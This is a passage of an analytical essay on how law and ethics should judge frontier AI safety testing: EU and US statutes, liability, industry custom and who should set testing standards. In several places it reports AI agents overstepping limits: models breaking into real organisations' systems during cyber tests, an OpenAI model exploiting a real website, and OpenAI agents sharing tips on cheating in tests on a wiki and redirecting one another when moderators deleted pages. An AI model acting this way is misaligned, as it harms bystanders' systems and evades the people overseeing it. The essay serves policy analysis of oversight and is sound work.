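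"State of the art" doesn't always mean the latest research. The international standards body ISO defines it by the "consolidated findings" of science, technology and experience, which excludes a result that one laboratory reported last month. Developers also produce some of the frontier research on testing, so a company that publishes less may slow the advance of the standard that applies to it.

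The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the harmonised standards were not ready, which is a risk when a law relies on standards that are still being written.

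### Safe harbours

A presumption of conformity helps a company satisfy a regulator, while a safe harbour protects the company from a claim or penalty. Hurwitz and Lu expect that courts will not treat AI standards as safe harbours unless a statute requires it.

Texas's AI governance act creates a limited safe harbour. The act bans, among other things, AI systems intentionally designed to encourage self-harm or crime. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of a risk framework for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or with another recognised framework. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through red-teaming. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a similar defence, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

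These defences work only against the state's enforcement of its AI act, so a Texas developer that follows NIST's framework can still lose a negligence suit. The closest model for a safe harbour against lawsuits by injured people is Ohio's 2018 data-security law. It gives a business a defence to tort claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

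NIST is a government agency that sells no AI models, which gives its AI framework an advantage over guidelines that developers write. But the framework is general. Organisations that follow it identify, measure and manage their risks, but largely choose their own tests and decide what result is acceptable. A developer that attempts each challenge once and records its reasons might follow the framework as well as one that attempts each challenge 30 times. A safe harbour therefore protects more of a developer's own choices when the standard it names is more general.

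A detailed standard creates the opposite problem by removing a reason to test beyond it. In the hospital case, going from ten tries to 30 would have cost $40,000 and nearly doubled the chance of finding the dangerous ability. If a statute protected every developer that made ten tries, paying for the other 20 would not reduce any developer's damages. The same protection would also stop developers from adding useless tests to impress a jury, as in the loop that Gibson described. A legislature has to judge whether developers more often skip useful tests or add useless ones, and for AI nobody has good data on either.

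One compromise is to let a standard count as strong evidence, which a jury can still reject, much as the new malpractice restatement treats practice guidelines. Another is to make the safe harbour expire after a year or two unless an independent reviewer confirms that the tests still work.

California and New York offer developers almost no safe harbor. California's SB 53 does let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equally strict. The developer must first declare that it intends to do so, and failing to meet the federal rule then violates SB 53. Apart from that, both states' laws expressly preserve duties and remedies under other law, so a developer can't defeat a negligence claim just by proving that it complied with SB 53.

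### Breaking the statute and obeying it

When a developer breaks its framework and injures someone, the violation can settle the question of carelessness under negligence per se, if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protects people like the victim. California uses a slightly weaker version, in which the violation creates a presumption of carelessness. The developer can rebut it by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

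The hospital patient would probably fail at the first step, because SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A criminal who directs a model to write malicious software doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, even if the software shuts down a hundred hospitals.

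Suppose an AI agent attacks the hospitals on its own and 60 patients are seriously hurt. The developer had promised in its framework to test whether the agent could break out of a restricted network, but skipped the test. The act addresses this kind of event, and the patients can cite the developer's explicit duty to "comply with" the framework.

The developer would reply that the legislature wanted transparency and never decided that this particular test was necessary. This objection has some merit, because in negligence per se courts normally rely on legislators' judgement about safety, and here the judgement was the developer's own. But the developer also knew when it wrote the promise that it would be legally bound by it. A fair solution would be to presume carelessness when the broken promise was specific and concerned the danger that hurt the patients, while letting the developer prove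 that it had replaced the test with something at least as good.

New York's act creates no private right of action, so an injured person can't sue simply because a developer violated it. But the act preserves existing remedies, so the person can still sue for negligence, and the violation might help their case. New York's courts have long held that violating a statute that imposes a specific duty can establish negligence by itself, while violating an agency rule is only evidence of negligence. A detailed testing rule from the Department of Financial Services might therefore carry less weight in a civil suit than a short provision in a statute.

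Breaking a statute is usually stronger evidence of carelessness than obeying it is of care. Legislators write rules in advance for a whole industry, often after bargaining over what it will accept, and cannot foresee every case in which a careful company would do more. A driver who stays under the speed limit in thick fog can still be going too fast. SB 53 sets an especially low minimum because a developer can comply by keeping weak promises. Evidence of compliance should therefore help the developer only to the extent that its promises were good.

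### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers injury to people, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their private property or data. A hospital could not use it to recover its own lost income.

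The directive resembles negligence per se in one respect. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Courts will have to decide which duties in the AI Act count as such requirements. A duty to evaluate a model is harder to fit into this category than a duty to make a medical device accurate, because the duty to evaluate concerns the company's conduct rather than the product itself.

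A manufacturer can still escape liability if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is much narrower than a defence of custom. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge, not on the practices and safety standards in use in the manufacturer's industry. The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read.

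In the hospital case, nearly every developer stopped at ten tries or fewer. That would help the developer at least a little under American negligence law. If a published paper had already shown that more tries reveal more abilities, the common practice would be irrelevant under the directive's defence, because the developer could have discovered the problem. A rival's unpublished test results might not defeat the defence, since nobody else could read them.

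Knowledge gained after a product's release can also count if the product stays under the manufacturer's control. Many developers run their models on their own computers and update them often. If someone publishes a better test in June, a developer that still offers its March model in September may be unable to claim that a defect the test reveals was undiscoverable. Member states can also deny the defence altogether in some circumstances.

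### When federal law displaces a state claim

In the United States, a developer's best protection could come from Congress. Under the rule of preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law, which can defeat an injury claim before a jury hears any evidence about industry custom. Congress can displace state law expressly, or by regulating a field so fully that it leaves no room for the states. Federal law also displaces state law that would obstruct a federal purpose.

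The Supreme Court's decisions on product injuries depend heavily on what the federal government decided. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst during an operation. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed safety review, and federal law barred states from adding different "requirements". The court held that a jury's verdict would count as such a requirement, so the claim failed. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so a driver could not sue over her car's lack of an airbag.

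In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), by contrast, the court unanimously let the claim proceed. A boat's propeller had killed a woman who fell into the water, and her husband argued that the motor should have had a guard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, but the court reasoned that a decision not to regulate did not amount to a decision that nobody should be liable.

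AI testing currently looks much more like the propeller guard in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), which the Coast Guard had chosen not to require, than the catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where FDA approval before sale barred the patient's negligence claims. No federal agency has to approve a frontier model before release. In August 2026, leading developers agreed to let the government review their models voluntarily, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the arrangement. A developer could hardly argue that a voluntary and secret arrangement displaces the law of negligence. The arrangement is also weaker evidence of custom because it is secret, since a smaller developer can't be careless for ignoring thresholds it wasn't allowed to see.

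Federal law may change, and SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms. In December 2025, President Trump created a task force by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order can't itself repeal a state statute. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes a pending bill that would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and set a uniform national standard.

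The wording of any such act could determine whether injured people can still sue. An act that displaced only state statutes on frontier AI would leave negligence suits alone. One that barred states from imposing additional "requirements" might end many of those suits, given how the court read that word in *Riegel*. The court had reason to read it that way because an agency had examined the catheter. If Congress required developers only to follow their own frameworks and also barred state claims, developers would set both the minimum and the maximum of their legal duties, and no agency would have checked whether the tests worked.

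### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

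The companies promised four layers of control. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
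- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports the timetable that the White House then published:

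| By | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

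The December reports name SpaceX instead of xAI, which it had bought. The last promise is weaker than the rest. The White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had made similar promises in 2023, when they and ten other companies gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments that included internal and external testing before release. Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) names all 15 companies that had joined by September 2023. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index are on that list, and they were the only ones in the index to report testing by outsiders before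 releasing their flagship models.

That match doesn't show that the pledge caused the testing, though it is consistent with voluntary pledges having an effect. Companies that already intended to use outside testers had the least to lose by promising to. Four of the other five companies are based in China or France, so a White House pledge was unlikely to include them.

### How a pledge could become a custom

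The signatures alone are weak evidence of a custom. But if all six companies hire auditors by the deadline, a witness in 2027 could testify that hiring one is normal among the largest American developers, even though nobody would have been punished for refusing.

Suppose five of the signatories hire auditors and the sixth does not. In February 2027 the sixth releases an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. The patient can't sue to enforce the accord. But her lawyer can show the jury what the other five did, along with a document in which the company's leader agreed that the controls and audits were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The company would then find it hard to argue that nobody in the industry thought audits were important, or that audits weren't practical.

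The company still has a good argument on causation. An auditor hired on 31 December might have found nothing by February, so the agent would probably have gone on sale anyway. This argument gets weaker as audits accumulate. If the rivals' auditors have found several faulty controls and delayed two releases by 2028, the patient can argue that an audit would more likely than not have caught the problem.

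A developer could also defend itself by proving that it put all four of the accord's layers in place. Jurors should give this evidence limited weight until they know what the auditor examined. The accord's auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but a control can do so and still be too weak. For example, a developer that plans one attempt at each hacking challenge, and makes it, has a control that operates as intended even if one attempt is too few. The minimum standards due in January could fix this if they set a real minimum rather than letting each company write its own.

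The accord is weaker evidence than a practice that grew out of experience, because companies under political pressure may sign a document in front of the president for reasons unrelated to whether audits prevent accidents. The promise about hacking has a stronger basis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during testing, so the signatories had learned something from their mistakes, which is the usual reason for trusting custom.

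The pledge could also gain legal force through the statutes. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and California's and New York's laws require large developers to describe how they deal with industry-consensus best practices. A developer would find it difficult to leave out a practice that all six companies had agreed on at such a meeting. Once the practice is in its framework, a developer that fails to follow it faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

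Even if a developer keeps the accord out of its framework, SB 53 prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company covered by the act would break no law by ignoring the auditor deadline. But if it announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had only signed a contract with one, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty.

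## The argument that a test is acceptable because everyone uses it

Most appeals to common practice never reach a court. Researchers make them in social media posts, and companies make them in press statements and incident reports, often in half a sentence.

### Four public statements

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Futurism reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wrote that it "breaks with industry best practices followed by other major AI labs", though he conceded that Google and OpenAI also "have issues". Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, naming Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that customarily publish system cards. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, rejected the claim that the company had done no testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no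 results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, arguing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Common practice served here as an argument for a law, since requiring developers to publish frameworks and system cards could hardly be excessive if most already did so.

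The other two statements are defensive. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The company said the models had run without their usual safeguards against cyber misuse, "as is standard for cybersecurity evaluations". The UK AI Security Institute had said much the same about the settings behind its own incident that July.

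In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests. It did so only after Reuters had reported the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI defended itself by saying that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and added that it was "past time" to define one.

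None of these speakers claimed outright that a test is good enough because everyone uses it. Anthropic was describing its set-up, and it admits in the same document that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. But phrases like "as is standard" are reassuring because they imply that common use makes a test good enough.

### The missing premise

Written out, the argument would go roughly like this:

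1. Frontier developers commonly use this test.
2. What they commonly do reflects what informed people have learned.
3. Therefore the test is adequate.

Anyone can check the first premise by counting, but the result depends on which companies are included. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a survey of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by the day of launch. The nine companies included DeepSeek, which Barak had held up as an example to xAI.

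Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals went from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. He thought an "ought" needs a reason of its own. The word "adequate" implies an "ought", because calling a test adequate means that the developer need not do more.

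Suppose five developers all know about two tests. One costs $1 million and misses one dangerous model in ten. The other costs $10 million and misses one in a hundred. Both premises of the argument are true if all five use the cheaper test and understand it perfectly. Developers can learn from experience how often a test misses dangerous models, but whether missing one in ten is acceptable depends on how much harm such a model does, who suffers it and what else the $9 million could buy.

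The argument therefore needs another premise, perhaps that a test protects other people well enough if informed developers have settled on it. Few people would accept that without asking what the developers were trying to achieve when they chose the test.

Facts about what people do can still matter morally. In 1964 the philosopher John Searle argued that if a man says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that he ought to pay. Critics replied that Searle relied on an unstated premise, that people ought to keep their promises, but hardly anyone disputes it.

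Some criticism of AI developers likewise doesn't depend on common practice. In August 2025, British lawmakers complained that Google DeepMind had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late and with too little detail. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes their letter, which called the delay a "failure to honour" a commitment the company had made at an international summit. A spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments. If the company did break a promise, it doesn't matter whether its rivals' reports were also late.

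### Four reasons to follow a custom

The most familiar reason to follow a custom is that it reflects what people have learned from experience. A new climber can copy experienced climbers' knots without understanding them, because people who tied bad knots have fallen and others have noticed.

AI evaluation has had much less of this correction. A developer that misses a dangerous ability may never find out, because criminals don't disclose which model they used. Even a developer's own records can be hard to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The methods are also new, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science.

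People also form fair expectations based on what others usually do. A hospital that buys an AI model may reasonably assume that the developer ran the same tests as its competitors, so a developer that skipped them should say so. But that expectation doesn't show that the usual tests work, and it does little for strangers, who never relied on the developer.

Expectations can also protect developers, because it seems unfair to blame a company for breaking a rule that nobody had announced. OpenAI's defence has some force for this reason. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

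Still, the lack of a rule bears more on how much blame OpenAI deserves than on what it should have done. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June and one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page. A company doesn't need an industry standard to see that the moderators would want to know whose agents these were.

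When people need to coordinate, the fact that others do something can be reason enough to do it. Drivers in France keep to the right because other drivers there do, and the left would work equally well. Similarly, if all developers report how often their models solve a hacking challenge within ten tries, outsiders can compare the models. But a developer that allows 30 tries can still publish the figure for ten, so the need for a common measure doesn't justify allowing only ten.

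Finally, custom can matter because competitors deserve equal treatment. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". That is a good reason to apply the same rule to everyone, but not to make the rule lenient, since developers are treated equally whether they all must test for ten weeks or all may test for one. A restaurant fined for a dirty kitchen can fairly complain if inspectors ignore an equally dirty one next door, but that doesn't make its own kitchen clean enough.

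Fair expectations, coordination and equal treatment can be good reasons to use the same test as other developers, even if that test is poor. But a test's common use is a reason to think it detects dangerous models only if that use reflects accumulated knowledge.

### How much agreement proves

How much knowledge a custom contains depends on how the developers came to agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new test is as likely to be good as bad, and that any developer who studies it has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. Each approval is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3 times as likely if the test is good as if it is bad. If five developers study the test separately and all approve it, the odds that it is good are

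(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1,

or about 99%. If one developer studies the test and the other four copy the decision, the chance is only 70%. In both cases, the public sees five companies using the same test.

Developers can end up with the same practice without copying each other directly. Some may start from the same template, such as METR's (2025), which takes parts from the EU's code of practice. They may also use the same supplier. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular, an outside testing company, had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, which led to an OpenAI model exploiting a real website. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. Several companies trusted the environment, but this did not protect them, because the same mistake affected them all.

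Choi sees some reasons for optimism about consensus standards in AI, because the developers form a small community and build their systems in similar ways. That probably makes it easier for them to agree, but it also makes their agreement less informative, since people with similar training and tools are likely to overlook the same things.

Commercial pressure can have the same effect as copying, even if every developer makes its own decision. Suppose all five developers want a quick test, so each would adopt a good quick test 95% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. If all five adopt it, the chance that it is good is about 70%, so their agreement is no better evidence than one developer's unbiased opinion.

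Developers face competitive pressure to shorten safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. If its rivals did the same to keep up, a few days of testing would become common practice without anyone having shown that it was enough.

A developer that defends its testing method by pointing to years of use without a disaster is relying on weak evidence. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 74% chance of getting through 30 releases without one. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 300 releases. By then the latest models would be so much more capable than the first ones that the early successes would be little evidence that the latest ones are safe.

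### When a practice becomes a norm

Developers may all do the same thing without thinking that anyone has to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished such habits from rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If the members of a group go to the cinema on Saturday nights only out of habit, nobody blames a member who stays at home. But if the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, a man who keeps his on can expect criticism that the members generally think is justified. They treat the rule as a standard for their own behaviour as well as other people's.

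In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists, roughly, when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, and they must believe that enough others think they should follow it too. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever anyone else did or thought. Similarly, a developer that would run a biology test even if nobody else ran one or cared isn't following a norm, though it may be behaving well.

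Publishing a system card looks more like a norm than most testing practices do. Marks and Barak criticised xAI for not publishing one, and Hendrycks defended the company's testing without arguing that publication was optional. By the end of the year, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) was citing "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum". xAI now publishes its own "model cards", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Elon Musk, xAI's owner, seemed dismissive when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court about OpenAI's "safety card", replying, "Why would it be a card?" But the company seems to have accepted the norm, since it responded to criticism by doing what its critics wanted.

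Another possible explanation is that xAI mentioned best practices only because California's SB 53 requires frameworks to address them. xAI dated its framework 31 December 2025, the day before the act took effect. On Hart's account, someone who obeys a rule only to avoid a penalty does not accept it. A better test of xAI's attitude would be whether it kept publishing model cards if California repealed the act.

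The critics, Marks and Barak, both worked for xAI's competitors, and posts by two researchers can't show what most people in the field believe. The survey of Chinese models suggests that any norm of publishing results is much weaker in China.

Pledges to pause development seem to be losing whatever force they had. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused developers that had weakened or dropped their pledges of "moving the goalposts". Hart had this kind of criticism in mind, but here it came from outsiders. If the developers don't think it is justified, they share no norm of pausing.

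Bicchieri's account helps explain how such a norm can collapse. In an experiment she published with Erte Xiao in 2009, people decided how to divide money with a stranger. When what others had done conflicted with what others approved of, people did what others had done. A developer might similarly drop its pledge because its rivals had dropped theirs, even if they all still thought the pledges were a good idea.

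A practice can also be a norm and still be bad. Gentlemen once criticised each other for refusing to fight duels, and many sincerely accepted the criticism. Hart and Bicchieri explain how to tell whether developers hold each other to a certain test, but this doesn't establish that they should, because, as Hume argued, an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is" alone.

### Below the standard, or only up to it

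Testing below the industry standard can be a sound criticism of a developer even where meeting that standard would be a poor defence. The critic claims that a careful developer would do at least as much as its rivals, but the defence holds only if a careful developer need not do more.

Suppose a careful developer would test a certain model for six weeks, but most developers test for four. A critic would be right to fault a developer that tests for three weeks, which is less than its rivals do and less than it should do. But a developer that tests for four weeks can't defend itself by saying that its rivals do the same, because four weeks is still two weeks too short. If Learned Hand was right that a whole trade may lag behind what care requires, such cases could be common.

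A critic also has less to prove. Publishing a system card was clearly possible, and without one outsiders could not judge xAI's tests. That was enough for Marks's criticism, which did not depend on other companies' system cards being good. "One wonders what evals they ran," Marks wrote, and "whether they were done properly". xAI could have responded with an explanation, but Nolan reports that it did not respond when asked whether a system card existed.

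The comparison reverses when common practice goes beyond what care requires. If most developers add a useless week of testing only to impress a jury, as in the loop that Gibson described, then a developer can be only weakly criticised for testing a week less than its rivals, but has a good defence if it tested for as long as they did. Matching other developers is also a good defence when the practice only coordinates them, as with a common format for reporting results. It would be a fairly good defence for using a test that many developers had studied independently and used for years, in conditions where they would have noticed its failures.

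Calling a developer's testing "below standard" can also be unfair if the developer has replaced the usual test with a better one, or if the usual practice is dangerous. Before July 2026, a tester who kept an AI agent offline during a cyber test would have departed from what AISI called common practice, but the test would have been safer for everyone else.

That tester would also have been following an older custom from a related industry. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that technology firms had spent a generation isolating their software test environments so that malware samples, for instance, could not cause damage outside. An evaluator who connected an agent to the internet therefore met the standard of AI testers but not that of security firms. The security firms' custom deserved more weight on the danger to bystanders, because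 it was meant to protect them. It deserved less weight on how to measure an agent's full abilities, because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers can do this only by getting as close as possible to the real threat.

Critics sometimes use "standard" to mean something other than common practice. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that companies' safety practices were "below the bar set by emerging standards", including the EU's code of practice. A company can't answer that criticism by pointing to its competitors, because the institute was criticising them too.

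## Who may define acceptable safety testing

If common practice can't settle whether a safety test is good enough, somebody has to decide another way. In September 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. According to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), one question it planned to ask was whether companies should "be allowed to decide for themselves" if their models need independent testing.

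Standards bodies, government institutes, private auditors, insurers, juries and legislatures could all claim the right to decide instead. Each would do part of the job well and part of it badly.

### Five tests of legitimacy

A body that defines acceptable testing needs technical competence, because people will rely on its tests and a bad test will falsely reassure them. It also needs to be independent of the companies it judges. The people exposed to the risk should have a say, since they suffer the harm from mistakes and mostly can't avoid it. The body should publish its reasons in enough detail for outsiders to check them. Somebody also needs the power to change bad tests and to make companies act on bad results.

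These tests can conflict. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a strict rule on independence would exclude many of them. Publishing every reason for a decision might help criminals or rival developers. A body that consults everyone will take longer to fix its errors. No candidate passes all five tests, and how much a failure matters depends on what the body is deciding.

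### How to test and how much risk to accept

In the hospital case, one try at a hacking challenge had a 5% chance of exposing the dangerous ability, and 30 tries had a 79% chance. An expert can calculate those figures, but a testing engineer has no more authority than a nurse to decide whether the remaining 21% chance of missing the ability is acceptable. That decision depends on what patients stand to lose, what other people gain from an earlier release, and whether it is fair to make one group carry a risk for another.

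English law already makes a similar distinction between a doctor's skill in delivering a baby safely and the mother's right to decide which risks she will take. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not tell her of a 9 to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son suffered severe brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that doctors must tell patients about such risks, whatever other doctors usually say.

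The two questions aren't entirely separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. An evaluator who reports that a model is "below the threshold" has likewise decided how much evidence is enough. Choosing what to test for also involves values. The companies' usual categories of dangerous ability leave out chatbots that encourage self-harm, and that omission doesn't follow from any measurement.

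Experts have a strong claim to judge how often a test misses a dangerous model, a weaker claim to decide when there is enough evidence, and hardly any special claim to decide what risk other people should live with.

### Developers and the Frontier Model Forum

No one is more competent at safety testing than the developers. They have the unreleased models, the complete logs and the staff who have seen earlier tests go wrong. They can also compare methods through the Frontier Model Forum, which is useful while textbooks cover so little of the subject.

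The developers are far from independent. A developer profits from an early release, and all the Forum's members gain from a standard that they already meet. Competition between them doesn't solve this, because a stricter standard would raise everyone's costs. Future victims have no vote in the Forum. Outsiders can still trust the developers when they agree that a costly precaution is necessary, but somebody else should check any agreement that a precaution is unnecessary.

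### Standards bodies

A standards body brings engineers, companies and sometimes officials together in committees, circulates drafts for comment, and revises the standard every few years. At its best, this process draws on more experience than any single company has. It also leaves a record of who objected and why.

A company with enough money can sometimes buy the result of a vote on a safety standard. A private American fire-safety association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities routinely adopt as law. In 1980 the association was due to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. An expert panel had already supported it. Makers of steel conduit, led by Allied Tube, stood to lose sales, so they spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal.

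At the meeting, group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. Few of the recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none of them spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five recruits had not attended. The association's board later found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

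The plastic conduit's manufacturer sued, and a jury found that it had lost $3.8 million in profits, an amount tripled under antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube the immunity that protects people who lobby a government, because the association was private, even though governments adopted its code.

The steel companies may have had a point, since there was scientific reason to worry that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire. Packing the vote didn't settle whether that worry was justified. The vote also shows that open membership doesn't ensure that the people at risk are represented. Anybody who lived in a tall building could have joined the association, but only the manufacturers had enough at stake to pay for 230 people to attend. A committee on AI testing would have the same problem, because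 companies know they will have to run the tests, while the people who will be harmed don't yet know that they will be.

In Europe, the Court of Justice has brought privately written standards closer to public law. An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, sued its supplier after crushed stone laid under a Dublin youth centre swelled because it contained pyrite, damaging the building. The contract referred to a harmonised European standard for such stone. In *James Elliott* (2016), the court held that the standard was part of EU law even though a private body had drafted it, and that EU judges could therefore interpret it. It also held that an Irish court applying Irish sales law did not have to presume, as EU law did, that stone meeting the standard was fit for use.

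People have a good claim to read a standard that is part of the law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three about toys and one about nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

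The same reasoning should apply to AI standards that carry the AI Act's presumption of conformity. A patient could then find out whether a standard called for one try or 30. But free access could reduce standards bodies' sales and make them depend even more on the companies that send staff to their committees. It also wouldn't give patients a part in writing the standards.

### Government institutes

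A government institute can hire specialists, doesn't sell models and answers to voters through ministers. AISI illustrated these advantages when it published its own mistakes and changed its rules after the July incident, in which its test agents reached real organisations.

A public body, too, can impose risks on strangers while trying to protect them. In the same incident, the volunteers and companies affected had no say in whether AISI should connect those agents to the internet.

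An institute also needs developers to cooperate. If testing is voluntary, a company can decide which models to submit and what help to give. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Her letter also raised a problem of independence. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired ARIA, a public body that funds research, and had accepted a senior job at Anthropic. Onwurah called the plan to do both "a clear conflict of interest". McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, such as keeping Clifford out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford resigned on 6 September, four days after the job became public, but stayed on until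 November for the handover.

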